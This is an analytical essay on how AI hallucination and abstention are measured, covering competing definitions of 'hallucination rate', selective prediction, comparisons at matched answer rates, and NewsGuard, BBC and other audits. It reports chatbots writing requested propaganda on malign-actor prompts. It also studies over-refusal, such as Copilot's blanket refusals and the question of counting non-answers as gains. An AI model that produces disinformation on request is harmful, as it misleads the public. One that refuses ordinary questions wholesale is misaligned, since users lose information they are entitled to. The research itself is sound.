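Part of the difficulty may lie in acting on doubt rather than detecting it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. They measured a preference for answering or declining from the models' internal activity just before they responded, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance. Even so, the models leaned toward answering an average of 27 percent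 of the unanswerable questions (range 11 to 41 percent). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their finding supports the idea that a model's answer rate can change without its knowledge changing, but it does not show that benchmark scoring caused the failure.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly could still guess on prompts without one, such as those in NewsGuard's audits. They also describe sorting responses into correct, incorrect and declined as deliberately simple, since it treats small and dangerous mistakes alike.

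### KGHaluBench: the same pattern on longer answers

SimpleQA's answers are a few words long. *KGHaluBench* instead has models write about 200 words on a person, company, painting or other entity, including three specific facts. An automated filter first classifies each response as matching a reference description of the entity, failing to match it or declining to answer.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the pair from the first section with equal shares of correct answers, hallucinated on 30.00 and 58.67 percent of all questions. The benchmark's main results table counts only the questions each model answered, which gives 43.64 percent for Llama and 60.21 percent for Gemma. The gap between them is 29 points across all questions and 17 points across answered questions, and the same paper calls both figures hallucination rates.

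The results also include two generations of small OpenAI models. The shares of all questions below follow from the published rates.

| Entity-level results | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the description | 78.1% | 46.5% |
| Does not match | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Declined | 0.4% | 49.7% |
| Error rate among answers | 21.6% | 7.7% |

The false share fell by more than four fifths, but useful responses also fell, from 78 to 46 per hundred. If GPT-5 mini would have failed on about 36 percent of the entities it declined, it was no better at recognizing entities than its predecessor. The two models have almost the same accuracy score on the benchmark, at 48.1 and 49.6 percent. That score weights results by difficulty and gives a non-answer one of the three available points. The filter agreed with human judges only 79 percent of the time, so small differences on this test mean little,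 but the change in declined questions is much too large to be a grading error.

### AA-Omniscience and a third "hallucination rate"

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a test that penalizes incorrect answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Each incorrect answer therefore has a penalty of 1, equal to the credit for a correct one, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

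Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and non-answers. If partial answers are counted as non-answers, this equals *F* / (*F* + *N*). The term therefore has at least three meanings, which give very different results for the same responses.

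| Meaning of "hallucination rate" | Formula | Used by | o4-mini → GPT-5-thinking-mini | NewsGuard, August 2024 → August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-claim rate | *F* | OpenAI | 75% → 26% | 18% → 35% |
| Error rate among answers | *F* / (*C* + *F*) | *KGHaluBench*, main table | 76% → 54% | 26% → 35% |
| False share of responses that were not correct | *F* / (*F* + *N*) | Artificial Analysis | 99% → 33% | 37% → 100% |

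Artificial Analysis's version of the hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It is useful for spotting a tendency to guess, because it excludes questions the model answers correctly. But a model that answers everything and gets 99 percent right has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, because all its failures are wrong answers.

The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 50 percent, because 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it makes no new mistakes, but its rate rises to 67 percent (20 out of 30).

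### The scores in 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared, only four of 40 models gave more correct than incorrect answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leading scores have since risen substantially. The accuracy figures below and the first two hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its current results page, and the other rates are derived from them.

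| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | v1 | v1 | v1.1 |
| Correct | 65.4% | 67.2% | 79% |
| False | 22.0% | 23.8% | 12% |
| Non-answer or partial answer | 12.6% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Index | 43 | 43 | 67 |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% | about 57% |
| Error rate among answers | 25.2% | 26.2% | about 13% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the published hallucination rate rose by 9 points, but the false-claim rate rose by only 1.8 and the error rate among answers by 1.0. The newer model answered more questions, and the increase was split evenly between right and wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, each additional wrong answer cancels an additional right one, so the index did not change. Artificial Analysis says that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions, so it declined 6.6 percent outright, and partial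 answers presumably make up the remaining 2.4 points.

Fable 5.2's results are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the test had changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Most models' scores fell, and the company published old and new scores side by side with a warning that the drop "reflects the dataset change, not model regression". Since the newer test is harder, Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 is probably larger than the table suggests. The scores also partly reflect a second model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a mechanism that can pass safety-flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2's score carries a similar "fallback" label.

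News reports often give the hallucination rate without its denominator. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 index points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 percent, and correctly explains that the model answers more often when unsure. That rate means Opus 5 gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, though a reader could think that half of all its answers were false. The higher index means that its correct answers increased by more than its false ones.

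A low hallucination rate is just as easy to misread. In early December 2026, the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's page were 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 8 percent, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, however little it knows, so the rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

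The choice of denominator affects broader rankings too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10 percent of the company's Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. Fable 5.2's results therefore contribute about 7.90 and 2.14 points. If, in every hundred questions, it correctly answered one that it now declines, its accuracy would contribute 8.00 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, reducing the other contribution to 2.00. The total would fall from 10.04 to 10.00 even though the model answered more questions correctly.

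## Comparing error rates at the same answer rate

When two systems answer different shares of their questions, neither the false-claim rate nor the error rate among answers is enough to show which is more reliable. Comparing them at the same answer rate avoids this problem. The system that answers more often withholds its least certain answers until both answer equally often, and whichever then makes fewer errors is better at that rate. Machine learning researchers study such methods under the name selective prediction, and three experiments from 2026 apply them to language models. Audits of consumer chatbots can use only some of these methods.

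### Predictors that can decline

A selective predictor combines a predictor that answers every question with a rule that decides which answers to release. The idea goes back to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow studied in papers of 1957 and 1970. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for a rejection and zero for a correct answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, releasing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should release it only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system should release an answer only if *p* is greater than 0.8. Whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. The confidence thresholds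 that Kalai and colleagues want stated in benchmarks work the same way.

Chow's rule makes as few errors as any rule can at the same rejection rate, but it requires the exact probability that each answer is right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a system's confidence is only an estimate from data, as every language model's is. Researchers therefore try many thresholds and look at how the errors change.

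El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject much of its modern form. They defined coverage (the answer rate) and risk (the error rate among answers) and described the trade-off between them. A classifier can avoid all errors by answering nothing, so they asked how many cases it could answer if it had to be certain of making no errors. The best strategy is to answer only when every classifier of the permitted kind that fits the training data perfectly gives the same answer. In the worst case this means answering nothing, even for classifiers that draw a straight line between two groups.

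*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied these ideas to modern neural networks. One of its image classifiers got about 6.5 percent of all images wrong, but its error rate fell below 1 percent when it answered only the 79 percent it was most confident about. The error rate also depended heavily on how confidence was measured. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two confidence scores with the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. At an answer rate of 60 percent, the error rate was 10 percent when the score was the strength of the network's output, and more than 20 percent when the score was how much that output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network. The second error rate was higher because that score was worse at picking out the network's mistakes.

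### A curve from ten questions

Suppose systems X and Y answer the same ten questions and give a confidence score with each answer. We draw a system's risk-coverage curve by sorting its answers from most to least confident, releasing them one at a time, and calculating the error rate among the answers released so far. The table sorts each system's answers by that system's own scores.

| Answer rate | X's confidence in the answer just added | X's added answer | X's error rate among answers | X's false-claim rate | Y's added answer | Y's error rate among answers |
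|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | right | 0% | 0% | right | 0% |
| 20% | 0.95 | right | 0% | 0% | right | 0% |
| 30% | 0.91 | right | 0% | 0% | right | 0% |
| 40% | 0.86 | wrong | 25.0% | 10% | right | 0% |
| 50% | 0.80 | right | 20.0% | 10% | right | 0% |
| 60% | 0.73 | right | 16.7% | 10% | right | 0% |
| 70% | 0.66 | right | 14.3% | 10% | right | 0% |
| 80% | 0.52 | wrong | 25.0% | 20% | wrong | 12.5% |
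| 90% | 0.41 | right | 22.2% | 20% | right | 11.1% |
| 100% | 0.30 | wrong | 30.0% | 30% | wrong | 20.0% |

X gets 14.3 percent of its answers wrong when it answers 70 percent of the questions, and 30 percent wrong when it answers all of them. The curve of error rate against answer rate is jagged with only ten questions, but it usually rises fairly smoothly over thousands. Confidence scores affect the curve only through their order, so they can be useful without being accurate probabilities.

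In a hypothetical case, X's developer at first lets it answer only when its confidence is at least 0.6, then drops this rule a year later. The false-claim rate triples from 10 to 30 percent, but both versions lie on the same curve of error rate against answer rate, and X's ability to answer correctly has not changed.

X and Y, by contrast, have different curves. If Y answers everything, its false-claim rate is 20 percent, twice that of the cautious version of X. But when both answer 70 percent of the questions, Y makes no errors, while X gets one answer in seven wrong. Y's error rate is no higher than X's at any answer rate, and it is lower from 40 percent upward.

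Also, when two systems have the same answer rate, the choice of denominator doesn't affect which one ranks better. The system with the lower false-claim rate has the lower error rate among answers, the larger share of correct answers, and the lower "hallucination rate" as Artificial Analysis defines it.

The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average error rate among answers over all answer rates. Here it is the average of ten values, which is 15.3 percent for X and 4.4 percent for Y. The area depends both on how many answers are wrong and on how well the confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones. With three wrong answers in ten, X's area would be 30 percent on average if its scores were random, and 6.5 percent if the three wrong answers had the lowest confidence scores.

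Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If X's wrong answer in fourth place in the example had been in first place, the area would more than double, from 15.3 to 33.7 percent. That is worse than random scores would give on average, yet nothing would change at answer rates of 40 percent or more. Traub and colleagues recommend averaging the false-claim rate instead (they call this "generalized risk"), which would raise X's result only from 11 to 14 percent. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the choice of measure substantially changed the rankings on five.

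Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a real difference between two ways of deciding which of a model's answers to release. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions. The simpler method was a filter that prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was true. The other was a trained selector, a copy of the model that had learned from 8,000 examples to recognize correct answers. Averaged over two confidence thresholds, the selector released answers to more of the questions than the filter did (30.9 percent against 20.2 percent), yet a smaller share of its released answers were wrong (14.5 percent against 23.0 percent).

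Both methods chose from the same set of answers, so the whole gain came from choosing better. The false-claim rate barely changed, from about 4.6 to 4.5 percent, while the share of questions answered correctly rose from about 16 to 26 percent. An audit that published only false-claim rates would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The selector did worse on a second dataset, for which Terven and colleagues did not readjust it. It still beat the filter there, but declining everything would have scored better under their scoring rule.

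### Testing abstention methods at matched answer rates

Zhang and colleagues explain why the usual metrics cannot show which model is better at abstaining. Any score over all questions has to give non-answers some value. A non-answer counts the same as a wrong answer in accuracy, and halfway between a wrong and a correct answer in accuracy minus the hallucination rate. In the hallucination rate it counts the same as a correct answer, so withholding answers at random lowers that rate. If *C* is the share of questions answered correctly and *N* is the share left unanswered, accuracy ranks models by *C*, the hallucination rate by *C* + *N*, and the difference between them by *C* + *N*/2. The error rate among answers avoids assigning non-answers a value, but only by ignoring how many there are.

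*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often coding models refer to software packages that don't exist. It reports both the share of package references that are invented, which leaves out refusals, and the share of responses that contain an invented package, which counts a refusal as a response without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or returned no usable code 1.27 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini did so 31.51 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely to invent a package whenever they wrote code, this difference alone would make GPT-5.4-mini's rate per response about 31 percent lower.

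Zhang and colleagues compared two approaches to abstention in three open models on three factual benchmarks. In abstention training, a model learns to say "I don't know" by itself, so it has one fixed answer rate. In selective answering, a model answers every question, and a separate confidence score determines which answers to withhold. Moving the score's threshold changes the answer rate, so the researchers could make the original model answer exactly as often as the trained one, which they call "matched coverage".

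Comparing error rates at the same answer rate can reverse a ranking. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B performed on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, after training with each of two methods, UCPO and TruthRL.

| | UCPO | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| False-claim rate | 4.0% | 20.5% |
| Error rate among answers | 27.4% | 40.5% |
| Original model's error rate at the same answer rate | 19.8% | 46.3% |

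UCPO looks far more reliable than TruthRL by either of the usual rates because it answers only one question in seven. At UCPO's answer rate, the original model with a simple threshold would have made fewer errors than UCPO, but at TruthRL's answer rate it would have made more errors than TruthRL.

The averages over all nine combinations of model and benchmark show the same pattern. UCPO's error rate among answers was 32.0 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the original model at the same answer rates. R-Tuning, an older method, had an error rate of 29.0 percent, against 23.6 percent for the original. Only TruthRL had a lower error rate than the original, at 26.9 percent against 31.3 percent.

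Zhang and colleagues then asked whether TruthRL made models better at answering or better at choosing what to decline. At a fixed answer rate *a*, the error rate among answers is

*e* = (*E* − *g* − *N* × *d*) / *a*

where *E* is the original model's forced-answer error rate, *g* is the net share of questions that training turned from wrong to right, and *d* is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B got about 39.8 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, wrong when it answered all of them. At an answer rate of 72.7 percent, the threshold and TruthRL were almost equally good at choosing, with *d* at 86.8 and 86.2 percent. But TruthRL had also corrected a net 4.5 percent of the questions, so its error rate was 16.2 percent instead of 22.1.

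On average, *d* was 84.3 percent for TruthRL and 84.6 percent for the threshold, so TruthRL's whole advantage came from better answers. This result depends on the confidence score. With the cruder score based on word probabilities, TruthRL was also much better at choosing which questions to answer.

If that is right, a developer could train a model purely for accuracy and add a threshold afterward. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched answer rates, by 3.55 percentage points on average. With their best confidence score, the combined method beat UCPO by 9.4 points and R-Tuning by 8.1. It beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, and the method did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two. All three models are small and answered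 short factual questions from memory.

TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When Zhang and colleagues also gave −1 for "I don't know", Qwen2.5-7B kept answering nearly everything. When they raised the reward for "I don't know" to −0.9, the model's answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference. A developer that slightly adjusted such a reward could unintentionally cause a large jump in the non-answer rate between annual audits.

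### Asking for a best guess

When no confidence score is available, researchers can ask the model for the answer it withheld, as Zong and colleagues did in *I-CALM* after every "I don't know". With an answer to every question, they could treat each "I don't know" as a prediction that the model's answer would be wrong, and score those predictions as doctors score a medical test.

- The error capture rate is the test's sensitivity: of all the questions the model would get wrong, the share it declined.
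- Correct answer retention is its specificity: of all the questions the model would get right, the share it answered.
- Abstention informedness, *J*, is the sum of the two minus 1. It is 1 if the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, and about 0 if it declines at random.

Retention matters because a model can avoid many errors by declining questions indiscriminately. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3 described such concepts as if they were real 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. But the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline relatively often on real ones, so part of their apparent reliability came from answering fewer questions of either kind.

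The table compares three ways of getting GPT-5 mini to abstain on PopQA. The first is a prompt that only allows "I don't know". The second is the full I-CALM prompt, with its confidence score, points and principles. In the third, Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence score and withheld the least confident answers until the answer rate matched I-CALM's. The false-claim and forced-answer error rates are calculated from the published figures.

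| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | "I don't know" allowed | I-CALM | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 29.0% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| False-claim rate | 6.4% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Error rate among answers | 22.0% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Error capture rate | 87.7% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Correct answer retention | 46.8% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| *J* | 0.345 | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Forced-answer error rate | about 52% | about 55% | about 54% |

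The false-claim rate varies by a factor of three, while the forced-answer error rate stays within about 3 points.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved *J* by an average of 28.7 percent across three models over the best alternative at the same answer rate. *J* rose by 78 percent for Llama 3 8B and 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but fell by 8 percent for GPT-5 mini, where the simpler threshold was better at picking out errors.

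*J* still depends partly on the answer rate. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of the questions, though it could get about 48 percent right. Even if all its answers had been correct, it would have withheld two fifths of the correct answers it could give, so *J* could not have exceeded about 0.60. At I-CALM's answer rate, the maximum was about 0.79. The gap between 0.345 and 0.444 therefore does not prove that I-CALM's prompt made the model better at choosing which questions to answer. Comparing I-CALM with the threshold on stated confidence is fairer because their answer rates match.

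Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often the model answered. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence score from I-CALM, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 56 to 25 percent. Changing the announced points had less predictable effects. In a version without the principles, they multiplied the penalty for a wrong answer by 100. To maximize its score, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99 percent confident, but the error rate among answers stayed at about 42 percent. Multiplying the reward for "I don't know" by 100 reduced that error rate to 28.5 percent, although declining every question would have earned the most points. The model was responding to the points, but not by calculating which choice would score best.

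### What carries over to audits of consumer chatbots

Consumer chatbots don't usually give confidence scores with their answers, and even the programming interfaces that Zong and colleagues used for GPT-5 mini and Gemini provided no word probabilities. Each audit therefore gives only one point on a chatbot's curve of error rate against answer rate.

One measurement of each system is enough to compare them if one system answers more often and also has a lower error rate among its answers. If a system declines the questions it is least sure of, answering more of them should raise its error rate. A system that does better on both measures must then have a better curve of error rate against answer rate, as in the experiment by Terven and colleagues. NewsGuard's two July audits meet this condition, since the answer rate rose from 71 to 95 percent while the error rate among answers halved. The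 BBC's two rounds also meet it. NewsGuard's August comparison does not, because both rates rose, and neither does OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini, because both fell. The test is less reliable for chatbots that decline questions for policy reasons, since those questions may be easy ones. It also cannot correct for a change in the questions between audits.

Even if an auditor obtains scores for a whole curve, reducing it to a single area could still mislead. The leading chatbots now answer nearly everything, so the part of the curve near a 100 percent answer rate matters to their users, but the area gives equal weight to performance at a 10 percent answer rate. Real curves can also cross. When Zhang and colleagues added a threshold to a TruthRL model, the resulting model sometimes did better than their own method at low answer rates but did worse toward the upper end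 of the range that both could reach.

That range had an upper limit because a threshold can withhold answers but cannot recover those a model has already declined to give. Two audits therefore have to be matched at the lower of their answer rates. For NewsGuard's August audits, that is the 69 percent of 2024, so the 2025 chatbots would have to withhold 31 of every 100 responses, 35 of which were false. The error rate among the remaining 69 answers would be 6 percent if all 31 withheld responses were false, and 51 percent if none were. The error rate among answers in August 2024 was 26 percent, which lies between these bounds, so they do not show which year was better.

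The range narrows under assumptions about how well the chatbots could choose which answers to withhold. If they withheld answers at random, their error rate would stay at 35 percent, well above the 2024 figure. Qwen2.5-7B, which had a roughly similar forced-answer error rate on TriviaQA, withheld 27 percent of its answers, and 87 percent of those were wrong. If the 2025 chatbots had chosen equally well, their error rate at the 2024 answer rate would have been about 12 percent, less than half the 2024 figure. Whether the chatbots got better or worse at a matched answer rate depends on how well they could choose, which NewsGuard's audit did not measure.

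Repeated sampling can supply a confidence score for any chatbot, since it requires only the chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues used a version called semantic entropy, asking each question ten more times and grouping the answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. Higher entropy means the answer is less certain. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.80 if they split seven, two and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A NewsGuard audit of 300 prompts would require collecting and grouping 3,000 more responses.

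Repeated sampling works best for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It can miss consistent errors, as Terven and colleagues note, and these are probably common in audits of false news claims. A chatbot that finds the same propaganda site in every search will repeat the same falsehood ten times, with an entropy of zero. In the test of Russian disinformation by Alyukov and colleagues, three of the four chatbots rarely changed their verdict when asked again, so repeated sampling would hardly separate their false answers from their true ones.

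An auditor could instead ask the chatbot how confident it is. Stated confidence worked fairly well for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, but asking for it can change how often a model answers, so the auditor should ask in a separate message after the chatbot has responded. Stated confidence may also fail on propaganda, because a chatbot can cite several sources that all copied the same story.

The most direct remedy is to ask for a best guess after each non-answer, which gives an estimate of the forced-answer error rate instead of bounds. But the guess may differ from what the chatbot would have said if it had not declined. The I-CALM prompt stated in advance that the model would have to guess after any "I don't know", which could make declining more or less likely. Asking in a separate follow-up message avoids this, but a chatbot that has just declined may hedge its guess or answer from memory, while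 next year's version may search the web before answering the same question. NewsGuard's "malign actor" prompts often ask for a false article rather than a fact, so there may be no best guess to request. In that case, a second request would test how easily the chatbot gives in to pressure.

The follow-up also has to happen at the time of the audit. NewsGuard could ask for best guesses in its next edition, but rerunning the August 2024 prompts now would not show what ChatGPT and other products would have said then, because their models have since changed.

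## What counts as a non-answer and how bad it is

Every rate discussed so far depends on which responses count as answers. This is usually easy to decide on a trivia benchmark but often not in a news audit, because a chatbot may repeat a false story while adding that it could not confirm the details, or decline to write an article while explaining that the story is false. Auditors have classified such responses differently, and they also disagree about how much harm a non-answer does.

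### Refusals and hedged falsehoods

NewsGuard's monthly monitor, which began in July 2024, counts both misinformation and non-responses as failures. It classes a falsehood repeated with a caveat as misinformation. NewsGuard's June 2024 audit of the same ten chatbots counted refusals as successes. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports the results of giving each chatbot 57 prompts about 19 false narratives from a network of fake local news sites. Of the 570 responses, 152 stated the falsehood outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 declined to respond. Sadeghi combined the debunks and refusals into 389 responses with "No Misinformation". By the monitor's definition, the June fail rate would have been 57 percent.

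The headline figure of 31.75 percent includes the 29 hedged responses, even though they had their own category, "Repeats with Caution". Without them, the figure would have been 26.7 percent. A year later, *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) cited 31.75 percent as the rate at which the chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation, without mentioning the hedged responses.

Five points are enough to reverse a trend. The first monthly edition, in July 2024, had a false-claim rate of 30 percent. If hedged falsehoods count as false in both months, the rate fell by nearly 2 points from June. If NewsGuard had counted them as non-answers in June and adopted its present rule in July, the rate would have risen by more than 3. (Neither figure is good evidence about the chatbots, since the June audit covered only Russian narratives.)

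Even using the same rule for non-answers every year can mislead if chatbots start to hedge more. For example, they might stop saying that they lack the context to judge a story and instead report what some websites say about it, with a warning that they could not confirm it.

| Per 100 responses | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated outright | 15 | 15 |
| Falsehood with a caveat | 5 | 20 |
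| Non-answer | 30 | 15 |
| Debunk | 50 | 50 |
| False-claim rate if hedged falsehoods count as false | 20% | 35% |
| False-claim rate if they count as non-answers | 15% | 15% |

The false-claim rate rises by 15 points under NewsGuard's rule and does not change under the other. NewsGuard's announcements of the August results don't include the share of false responses that came with a caveat. In June 2024 the share was 16 percent. If it was the same in August 2025 but zero in August 2024, outright falsehoods rose by about 11 points over the year instead of 17.

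NewsGuard's rule is reasonable for provably false claims, because a caveat still leaves the reader thinking the claim may well be true. But while a claim is still spreading, the evidence may support only some doubt. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the companion to the BBC and EBU study, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) ask assistants to convey "the level of certainty that is warranted" and list an over-confident tone as a fault. An auditor who rates a hedged falsehood the same as a confident one cannot detect that an assistant has started hedging false claims it used to state confidently.

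*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses another definition of abstention. Its instructions for an automated grader count a response as an abstention if it explicitly expresses uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer is accurate, so a falsehood with a clear caveat could pass as an abstention. The instructions are not entirely consistent, because they also exclude responses in which the model expresses doubt but keeps trying to answer, so two graders could easily classify the same hedged response differently.

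### Prompts that a chatbot should decline

A third of the monitor's prompts ask the chatbot to produce disinformation. Many people would want it to refuse, but a bare refusal counts toward NewsGuard's fail rate. Suppose two chatbots both debunk the claim in response to all 20 innocent and leading prompts, but one refuses the ten malign-actor prompts without comment and the other writes the propaganda. Both have a fail rate of 33 percent, although only the second has produced any falsehoods. If the first had also said that the claim was false, NewsGuard would have rated its refusals as debunks. That would be a better response, but the improvement is small compared with the difference between refusing and complying.

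NewsGuard treated refusals more favorably in an audit of voice assistants. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims, using the monitor's three types of prompt. Gemini repeated the claim in 14 of its 60 responses, ChatGPT in 13 and Alexa+ in none. NewsGuard credited Alexa+ with a "0 percent fail rate" because it declined every time, and presented it as proof that developers can build audio models that block falsehoods.

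In this audit, "fail rate" means the false-claim rate. Alexa+ could have had a high fail rate under the monitor's older definition, depending on how many of its 60 responses were bare refusals, which Blachez and colleagues don't report. They say Alexa+ often explained why the claim was false, so their word "declined" covers some responses that the monitor would count as debunks.

NewsGuard has therefore used at least three scoring systems:

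| | Bare refusal | Falsehood with a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Russian narratives, June 2024 | Counts as "No Misinformation" | Separate category, included in the headline rate |
| Monthly monitor | Non-response, included in the fail rate | Misinformation |
| Voice assistants, February 2026 | Non-response, left out of the fail rate | No stated rule; false responses repeat the claim "authoritatively" |

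In the voice audit, the rate of falsehoods also depended heavily on the type of prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini together produced falsehoods in response to 19 of 40 malign-actor prompts, but only 8 of the other 80. More than two thirds of their falsehoods therefore came from requests that most people would want them to refuse. If the monitor's chatbots behave similarly, a trend in its overall rate may mostly reflect how willing they are to help propagandists, and be a poor measure of how well they inform other users.

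This also affects how to interpret the fall in non-responses to zero in August 2025. The ten chatbots gave no bare refusals to that month's 100 malign-actor prompts. In each case they either debunked the claim or produced the disinformation.

### Whether no answer is better than a false one

NewsGuard objects to non-responses because a user who asks about a false story and gets no answer still does not know that it is false. Its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* calls a chatbot that keeps avoiding such questions "an incomplete product". Yezza and colleagues similarly object that guardrails can keep users from legitimate news. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot replied that it would check, and RTBF could get nothing further from it.

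Others prefer a non-answer to a wrong answer. Before the European elections of 2024, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International tested chatbots on questions about voting. Its director, Michael Meyer-Resende, told Euronews that "it's better for them to refuse to answer than to give false answers". Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections, and called the restriction the "responsible approach" given the limitations of language models. In OpenAI's account of why models hallucinate, Kalai and colleagues write that "errors are worse than abstentions".

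The two sides have judged much the same reply in opposite ways. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* reports that Gemini, tested in four countries in June 2024, usually replied that it was still learning how to answer and directed researchers to Google Search. Sadeghi quotes nearly the same words as an example of a chatbot struggling to recognize and refute a false narrative. But Google had chosen to restrict Gemini, so such a reply shows little about what the model could recognize.

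The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of questions in mind. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* warns that false information about electoral requirements may cause people to miss a deadline or not vote at all. A voter who gets no answer, however, can look up the rules on an official website. The group's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* makes this assumption explicit, saying that it is better for users to get no information "and look elsewhere". A non-answer is much less safe in a data void, where looking elsewhere may lead users to the propaganda.

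An auditor can prefer refusals to wrong answers without counting them as progress in accuracy. In the same follow-up study, Copilot's incorrect and partly incorrect answers fell from 21 to 11 out of 50 because it refused questions in languages such as English and Portuguese. Democracy Reporting International concluded that Microsoft did not appear to have made a systematic effort to solve the problem.

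### How users react to a non-answer

Users dislike refusals, even compared with answers they suspect are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants rated false answers less accurate than correct ones but were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Average satisfaction with refusals ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on how often they occurred and whether they came with an explanation. A short explanation raised it from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 responses were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were.

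Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot's answers no more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer than when it never did. Participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave the chatbot that never declined better overall ratings than the ones that did, and they were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones. False answers may therefore do the most harm to people who dislike uncertainty.

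These ratings measure satisfaction, and Nahar and colleagues themselves call refusal the safer choice when a system does not know the answer. Ratings are also a poor guide to which prompts a chatbot should decline. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in their ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained almost none. An audit based on such ratings would hardly distinguish refusing a propagandist from refusing someone with an honest question.

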